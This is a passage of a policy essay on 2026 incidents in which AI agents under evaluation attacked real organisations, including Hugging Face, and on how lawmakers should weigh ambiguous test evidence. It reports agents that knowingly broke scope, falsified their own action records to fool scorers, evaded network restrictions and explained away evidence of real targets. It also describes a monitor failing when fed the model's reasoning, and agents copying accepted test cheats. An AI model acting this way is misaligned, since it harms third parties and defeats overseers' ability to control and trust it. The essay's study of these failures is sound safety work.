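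The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." So confusion doesn't excuse the agents that took part in the way it might excuse some of Anthropic's models.

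Two findings fit less well with the idea that each agent wanted only its own score. First, some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Many of them seem to have thought they had little left to lose, and other agents pressed them to volunteer. Second, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

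The agents therefore acted against their overseers' wishes in the sense that they did things they knew OpenAI hadn't allowed. The evidence that they had goals unrelated to the evaluation is much weaker. This distinction affects what to expect next, though a lawmaker may not care about it after an attack. An agent that cheats because it is stuck should behave better on tasks it can solve, whereas an agent with plans of its own might not.

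### Testing the reward-hacking explanation

OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model that did most of the damage. It found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the runs that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. This fits the reward-hacking explanation, although OpenAI looked for this kind of behaviour after the intrusions.

Anthropic came closer to running an experiment by building a simplified simulation of the situation OpenAI's agents had faced and testing its own models in it. None of the eight ordinary models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to attacks like the real one. It is weaker evidence that this happened at OpenAI,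 because the test used another company's models and a much simpler attack.

OpenAI also tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. Running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the evaluation more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT. But about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and a few agents could do a lot of damage because they shared their discoveries.

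According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training in May was assigned to fill in a spreadsheet but couldn't reach the online files the task depended on. It tried, unsuccessfully, to get around its network restrictions. This is a reason to doubt the objection, which some people might still raise, that the result has no bearing on models doing other work because OpenAI had told its models to hack.

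### What Anthropic's models took to be real

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the real internet as part of the simulation. In September it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

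By then, its researchers had replayed the incidents from various points, changing the evidence shown to the model to see whether its actions changed. If a false belief caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have stopped it in the replays.

Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays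 with or without the stronger evidence.

That result is strong evidence against a simple mistake. But when the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near-certainty that its target was real before it would stop. Anthropic calls this recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model explained away unwelcome evidence. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

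Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice denying permission cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer rules about scope would probably have helped this model a great deal.

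The third case shows how misleading a single run can be. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as a real company. In July Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign because the model was its newest, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. When researchers had given the model permission to quit without penalty, it reliably abandoned the task within four turns of losing its original target.

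To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. This evaluation awareness makes the results hard to apply to a model that mistakes a real situation for a fake one. Researchers can't ethically repeat the real event, and simulating it brings back much of the ambiguity that the real event removed.

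Anthropic also found a possible cause in its own decisions. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that taught it to accept failure and respect limits, and a second version without them. Anthropic released the second, which staff found much more usable, although its alignment scores were slightly worse. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Lawmakers who focus on the vendor's misconfiguration would miss this possible cause.

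### The letters from Congress and the missing logs

Some members of Congress doubted the July explanation before Anthropic withdrew it. On 10 August Rep. Greg Casar and other House members wrote to Anthropic to ask for the logs. They pointed out that the company had apparently inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, even though its own research had shown that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the inference in any other way.

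The reply didn't satisfy Casar. In a letter of 2 September, he quoted Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had correctly identified that its plan would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". He argued that a model that reasons its way out of a correct conclusion was what the members had been worried about. Anthropic's published experiments largely support him. He also complained that the company hadn't confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones, and there were in fact others.

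Anthropic had told Casar that the protections on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. His other main objection was that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. Anthropic had said in July that it couldn't release most of the transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. A company with something to hide would refuse too, so the refusal is weak evidence about what the logs contain. But without them, outsiders can't test the company's explanation against the others.

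In September Anthropic published the results of its safeguard tests and the Mythos 5 transcript, which covers one of the seven runs. The filters that block hacking on its public models would have stopped all three original incidents almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the researchers left the instructions out, the filters still flagged more than 40% of the models' turns. Anthropic's assurance therefore looks mostly right, although the company ran these tests too.

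OpenAI let outside investigators see far more, but it chose which dates METR could investigate, agreed with METR on a list of seven questions, and could redact non-public information. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The dates ended on 13 July, before the agents gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which is what a lawmaker considering a pause would most like to know. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms "extremely restrictive".

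Full access wouldn't have removed all the ambiguity. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious tests. The records were also far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule out that it had lied, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

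### Warning shot or publicity stunt

Most sceptics didn't deny that the attack had happened. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, objected to how OpenAI announced it, calling the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He thought the company had decided that any publicity was good publicity. That may explain the announcement's tone but not the attack, since Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier.

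Either side could quote OpenAI's reports, both published on 26 August. The blog post called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, while the technical report described "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. Both descriptions can be true, because an unusual accident can reveal a common weakness. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, said this might be the last warning shot people get.

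On the day of the first Anthropic letter, Casar, Ramirez and other members of Congress (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to hold hearings, and called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine". They wrote that Anthropic's models had "left the testing environment to hack another entity", which makes the models sound as if they had set out to attack a company. By Anthropic's account, the models were still trying to complete the exercise and went through a connection that should have been closed. But the members' letter understated OpenAI's incident by describing the work of hundreds of agents as that of one model.

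### Policies that depend only on the harm

The request for hearings didn't depend on those details, because executives should probably answer questions about real intrusions whether the cause was a flawed score, a mistaken belief or a vendor's failure. Whatever the cause, developers should probably also be required to isolate test environments, monitor them while they run and tell victims promptly. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic hadn't yet managed to contact the third.

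Live monitoring is a good example, because OpenAI had a monitoring system but wasn't using it on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the cause still matters to how a monitor should work. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

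State attorneys general have mostly avoided choosing a cause. A coalition of them said OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe threatened their states, according to a statement from the Iowa Attorney General. That phrase covers both accident and recklessness. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". "Complete" is too strong, since OpenAI had controls that the agents got around.

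The case for slowing AI development depends much more on the cause. Better isolation might be enough if the intrusions came mainly from badly isolated tests, but if training teaches models to cheat, later models could also cheat in places that nobody has isolated. OpenAI acted partly on the second possibility. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

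The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments that are not limited to these incidents. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could be useful under any of the four explanations.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The agents' motives matter less to that claim than what OpenAI knew beforehand. Hutchins had pointed out that a hacking crime requires someone to hack knowingly, which would be hard to show here.

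Some of the best evidence on whether the intrusions were foreseeable comes from OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It says the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

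## Acting on weak evidence: who has to prove what

Lawmakers don't always need to know why AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because a policy can be worth adopting even when its supporters are far from sure that the danger is real. This is the strongest objection to the argument that ambiguous results are poor evidence for settling policy disputes. The objection is right about policy, but it doesn't make the results more informative.

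### How probable a harm has to be

Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Suppose a measure costs C whether or not a danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the measure is worth adopting, on average, when

p > C / L

A measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1/20, or 5%. The table shows how two readers with different priors should respond to a test result.

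| Belief in the danger before the result | After a result with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 | After a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2%, still against the measure | 5.8%, now in favour |
| 30% | 32%, in favour as before | 56%, in favour as before |

A likelihood ratio of 1.1 changes the decision only for people who started between about 4.6% and 5%, while a ratio of 3 changes it for anyone who started between about 1.7% and 5%. An ambiguous result therefore decides the matter only for people already near the threshold.

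If a senator starts with a prior of 30% and cites the blackmail rate as her reason for supporting a bill, she is probably wrong about her reasons. She would have supported the bill even if Anthropic had never run the test. Her opponents would do better to argue with her about the prior or the stakes.

Forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial lowered their median probability of a disastrous outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the results. If a safeguard would prevent a tenth of that risk, and an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard would be worth up to $300 million for that year by their earlier estimate and up to $200 million by their later one. The trial should therefore have changed the median forecaster's mind about such a safeguard only if it cost between those two amounts.

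Disagreement among the forecasters mattered far more. Before the trial, a quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less, which makes the same safeguard worth at most $5 million. Another quarter put it at 1% or more, which makes the safeguard worth at least $1 billion.

People with such different beliefs can still agree on a cheap measure. If a measure prevents the same loss of 20 at a cost of 0.2, the threshold falls to 1%, so a reader who puts the probability at 2% and one who puts it at 30% should both support it. This may help explain how three states passed disclosure laws.

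### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but lawmakers can also wait. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 6% chance that the danger is real and expects a test to settle the question within a year. Acting now is worth 0.06 × 20 − 1, or 0.2. If she waits, she adopts the measure only if the danger turns out to be real. Even if a tenth of the loss would happen during that year, waiting is worth 0.06 × (18 − 1), or about 1.0, so she should wait even though 6% is above the threshold.

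For the reader at 30%, waiting is worth slightly more than acting now (5.1 versus 5.0). Acting now becomes the better choice if more than about 12% of the loss would happen during the year.

Both calculations assume that the test will give a clear answer. If the result is as ambiguous as the blackmail rate, neither reader gains anything by waiting, because neither will change their mind. The case for waiting is also weaker when a measure is easy to cancel, since lawmakers can adopt it now and drop it if the result is reassuring.

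The rule treats a 5% chance of losing 20 as being as bad as a certain loss of 1. That is sensible for losses that a society can absorb, but many people would accept a lower threshold for acting against a harm that nobody could recover from. Irreversibility can also be a reason not to regulate, because laws are hard to repeal and people can die when medical research is delayed. For the release of a model's weights, though, it is clearly a reason to delay, because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are public.

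The rule also ignores who bears the losses. A developer bears much of the cost of a delay, while an accident may mostly hurt third parties such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the accident's loss of 20, its own threshold is 50%, compared with 5% for society as a whole.

Someone who wants firm evidence of harm before supporting a rule should want equally firm evidence of the rule's cost, which can be just as uncertain. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes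 the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them. That is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement. But a legislator who votes against a measure with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 20 acts as if the probability were below 5%, even if she has no number in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that she should look for measures that make sense at almost any probability, which is another reason to prefer cheap ones.

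### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models assess their risks and adopt safeguards, subject to outside audits, before releasing them. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which seems to mean a study of how their abilities are developing. A lack of evidence wasn't his only reason, since he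 also complained that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Others wanted more evidence before governments acted. Rep. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, but his argument is reasonable. Critics made the same point about biology studies with no internet-only group.

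The AI policy newsletter Transformer replied that nobody should want the missing evidence, because the clearest proof that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe. It recommended "if-then" commitments, which Holden Karnofsky and others had developed. Under such a commitment, a company or government decides in advance which protections must be in place if a model reaches a given capability. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer could release it only after making sure that a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice.

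Commitments to restrictions that apply only once a test shows the capability should suit both sides, since someone who thinks it will never appear gives up very little by agreeing. The plan has to exist beforehand, though, because a legislature that starts work only when a model reaches the capability might need another two years. Transformer argued that the law should make companies write such commitments and keep to them, as SB 1047 would have done, without dictating their content.

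If-then commitments work less well when the test is ambiguous, because somebody must still decide whether the model has the capability. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. Another company could have waited for proof without breaking the same written commitment. A useful commitment therefore has to state whether it requires safeguards when the company can't rule out the capability.

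The demand for more evidence has a similar weakness. Newsom didn't say what a trajectory analysis would have to show before he would accept a bill like SB 1047, so nobody could tell when his condition had been met.

He has since become much more willing to regulate. He signed SB 53 a year after the veto, and on 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that go well beyond it. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors.

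Newsom had asked for evidence, and by then dozens of incidents had occurred. The intrusions in the summer showed that AI agents could harm real organisations. These events probably explain the testing and shutdown proposals. They explain the limit on recursive self-improvement less well, because it rests mainly on a forecast of what such a process would do.

None of the recommendations is law yet. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

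### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks, because some harms are much harder to study than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people and then check that it doesn't. It is harder to measure the subtler associations the model still makes when describing that group. Unprecedented harms are harder still to study, because the safety record looks good until the first one happens.

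The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Engineers took some comfort from that record, but it was weak evidence of safety. A shuttle that failed on average once in 25 flights would complete nine flights about 69% of the time, compared with about 99% for one that failed once in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, so anyone who was worried beforehand should have stayed worried.

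Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. But it is also a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because that provides the missing information.

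They list 15 objectives for process regulation. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would have to assess the risks of those models, let independent assessors do the same, and monitor the models after release. Other objectives cover security, computing power, shutdown procedures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the best. None of the objectives depends on knowing which AI risk is the most serious.

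In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. The United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they checked allowed the comparison in court. State laws have since filled some of the gaps in the United States.

Companies might object that 15 sets of paperwork are too much. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation burdens companies far less than a ban would, and that the leading developers have already promised to do much of it. They make a similar point about rules that apply to any model above a given cost or amount of computing power. These thresholds are a crude measure of danger, but if the rule only requires registration, a mistake means that a harmless company fills in some extra forms. This argument is convincing for registration but less so for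 independent assessments, which can take a lot of staff time and expose trade secrets.

Another objection is that process rules lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Their reply is weaker because the information is often unclear. A law that makes companies publish many ambiguous results gives advocates more to quote selectively, and a legislature might pass a bad rule because of a frightening number quoted without its caveats. The remedy is probably to require better information, such as exact counts and comparison groups, since requiring less disclosure would let companies choose which results people see.

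Process rules also can't stop an imminent accident. Casper and colleagues present theirs as the first step and leave decisions about bans until later, so their argument is little help to a government that has to decide this month whether to block a model.

### Letting policy follow the evidence

The seventeen researchers called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, but they weren't asking governments to do nothing. They also set four milestones: a classification of AI risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances.

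Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. For example, a public database of AI risks already existed, and they couldn't see what would meet the first milestone if that didn't. They worried that an industry could cite such milestones for years as a reason to delay.

Researchers who favour this approach have since proposed specific measures. They want governments to encourage testing before release, and to have developers and outside testers disclose test conditions, such as who paid and whether the testers could publish unfavourable results. They also want companies to report how people use their models after release. Researchers who break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards in good faith would get legal protection, similar to the protection some security researchers already have.

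Much of this would fit on Casper and colleagues' list. The two camps now disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model, and how urgently it should act in the meantime.

AI is usually only one step in a plan to cause harm, so one of the newer proposals is for governments to strengthen defences at the other steps. This is especially useful when evidence is ambiguous. Checks on people who buy biological materials would help whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a library book, so a lawmaker can support them without deciding what the Active Site trial showed.

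Letting policy follow evidence is difficult because AI research can go out of date within months, as the Active Site trial's results may have done. Supporters of this approach can reply that better evidence takes time in any field, and that if-then plans let people agree on a response before the results come in. Such plans work if their tests can keep up with the models, but an eight-week laboratory trial is too slow.

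### Who has the burden of proof

A burden of proof is a rule about who must show what, and how convincingly, before a government adopts a policy or a developer releases a model. It matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test result with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises this to 32%. If she can block the model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the developer can release it. If the developer can release it only once the probability is below 5%, the public has to wait, even though her evidence and beliefs are the same.

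Under the rule that puts the burden on her, she would need evidence about 2.3 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one to block the model. Under the other rule, the developer would need evidence about eight times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one to release it. In Kaur's calculation, 520 clean answers were 0.77 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so the developer would need about eight such results, each from a new, independent set of prompts.

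A burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. No feasible number of clean answers would be enough to rule out very rare harms, and good behaviour is less convincing from a model that recognises tests. A strict requirement to prove safety could then keep safe models off the market along with dangerous ones. A regulator who has to prove danger may also be unable to do so if the company holds the evidence. Rep. Casar couldn't properly check Anthropic's explanation of its intrusions without the logs.

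The choice of who has to prove what also affects how hard people try to resolve the ambiguity. A developer that can release a model unless the government proves it dangerous has little reason to pay for a better test. A developer that must prove its model safe has a reason to pay for one, although it may look for a test that the model will pass.

### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI, and none is law. They share some features but assign the burden of proof differently.

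Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the very largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the threshold rule, counting the benefits people would lose without the model as the harm of blocking it. It shares the rule's weakness, which is that the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

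Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary finding would be enough for an order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have "the burden of justifying the order". Weak evidence might therefore be enough to suspend a model briefly, but the government would need to make a better case to keep it off the market.

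Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards earlier, rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent". The objection is a good one, because evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late to use, and most evaluation results are about what a model could do and don't show that it is about to do it.

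*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would also produce evidence, because it would require verifiers to report at least every six months and to describe any important limits on what they could see. That would help readers distinguish a clean result from a restricted investigation.

Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would survive. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

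Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's December article on the bills reports that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval systems usually put the burden of proof on the applicant, as with new medicines, so an ambiguous safety test would favour delay. But if a law told the regulator to approve every model it couldn't show to be dangerous, the same test would favour release.

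Schiff's argument for regulation doesn't depend much on test results. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he said in October that there was "too much profit motive" for companies to police themselves, and that competition puts any company that slows down for safety at a disadvantage. Someone who doubts that the blackmail tests reveal anything about a model's goals could still accept his argument. A critic would have to argue that lawsuits, customers or voluntary commitments are enough to keep companies careful.

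The SAFE AI Act is a legislative outline by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In the announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That would put a burden on developers, though one that is easier to meet than proving that a model is safe. Jacobs described a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would presumably have to demonstrate that danger.

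Transformer reports that the act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. The evaluators could see the evidence directly, which would make it easier for the government to meet its burden of proof. Liability would bring a developer's own threshold closer to society's, because the developer would pay for more of the damage. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

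Two other proposals show how much the default can matter. The American AI Security Act, which Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced with a Republican colleague in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review each model. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

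Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic would benefit from rules that make models hard to block, but requiring a judge's approval would also protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

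| Proposal | Who has to make the case | Likely effect of ambiguous evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary, for an emergency order | The model stays in use, apart from a possible 45-day suspension |
| MONITOR Act | Probably the developer, when it seeks approval | The model waits, unless the law tells the regulator to approve it by default |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The developer before wide use, and the government for an emergency stop | Release depends on what counts as "homework", and an emergency stop is unlikely |
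| American AI Security Act | The NSA, within 30 to 60 days | The NSA can recommend precautions, but release can go ahead if the government runs out of time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, before a federal judge | The model stays in use |

President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

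## What makes evaluation evidence harder to misread

Whichever of these bills passes, somebody will still have to decide what a test result means. Better experiments, fuller reports and more access for outsiders would all help, but they solve different problems. Careful controls, for example, don't make an experiment harder to quote selectively.

### Testing the rival explanations

Researchers can separate rival explanations by changing one thing at a time, as DeepMind did with Gemini's shutdown instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used this method to test whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, a question raised by the Hugging Face attack. The study includes 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents.

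Each agent got a programming problem and tests to check its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and asked any agent that couldn't finish to stop and explain why. Agents that broke the ban to get past the faulty test counted as cheating.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's submissions, it cheated 33% of the time in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also contained an extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so the increase could have come from teamwork, the extra sentence, or both. Further experiments separated the effects of teamwork and the sentence.

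| | Without the sentence about acceptance | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working alone | 4 of 60 cheated (7%) | 30 of 68 cheated (44%) |
| Agent on a team with an empty record | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 133 of 408 cheated (33%) |

The sentence caused the difference. If being on a team had caused the 33% rate, the chance of four or fewer cheats among the 68 team agents without the sentence would have been less than one in a million. This calculation treats the agents as independent, which they weren't because they shared a small set of problems, but the gap is still too large to be due to chance.

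Vaid next examined whether agents copy cheats they see. In the live teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference may not all come from copying, because the agents who saw a teammate's cheat may have been working on problems where cheating was easy. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record. After seeing one planted cheat labeled "accepted", Luna cheated 96% of the time, up from 44%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

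The agents may have copied because the label seemed to give them permission, or because the cheat showed them a method that worked. In either case, a company should fix the automated checks that accept bad work. If it believes the second explanation, it should also delete rejected cheats from anything other agents can read.

Both explanations have some support. When the researcher added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the apparent permission mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

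The experiments suggest that a clean test of one agent is weak evidence about hundreds of agents that can talk to one another. That is relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, but the experiments show little else about it, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and passing a faulty test is very different from breaking into another company.

Good controls also don't stop people from choosing the number that suits them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Someone who wants strict rules can quote the 94%, while someone lobbying for Anthropic can quote Claude's cheating rate of zero. The study cites other research in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so even the ranking of companies may depend on the set-up.

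### Saying in advance what would count

Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the sample size, the main measure, the analysis and a range of predicted results. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents a researcher from trying several measures and reporting the most striking one. The protocols will become public only when the article is published, so until then readers have to trust that Vaid followed them.

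Pre-registration usually settles which number will count. People in a policy debate also need to agree on how high or low that number must be to change a decision. One possible rule is to call a result alarming if its whole 95% interval lies above the chosen threshold, reassuring if the whole interval lies below it, and unresolved otherwise. The table applies this rule to the two biology studies from February 2026.

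| Study | 95% interval for the effect of AI | If the threshold is a doubling | If the threshold is a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, novices completing three laboratory tasks | 0.24 to 2.62 times | Unresolved | Reassuring |
| Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks | 2.63 to 6.87 times | Alarming | Unresolved |

The data are the same in both columns, so anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose the verdict. Setting it beforehand prevents this. The rule also gives unclear results their own label, which makes it harder to present an unresolved trial as reassuring.

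Thresholds are more useful when they trigger an action. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, argues that companies should decide separately when to start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. Filters that block questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for an alarming trial to start building them will be late. It could instead start after an unresolved result and be required to have the safeguards working after an alarming one.

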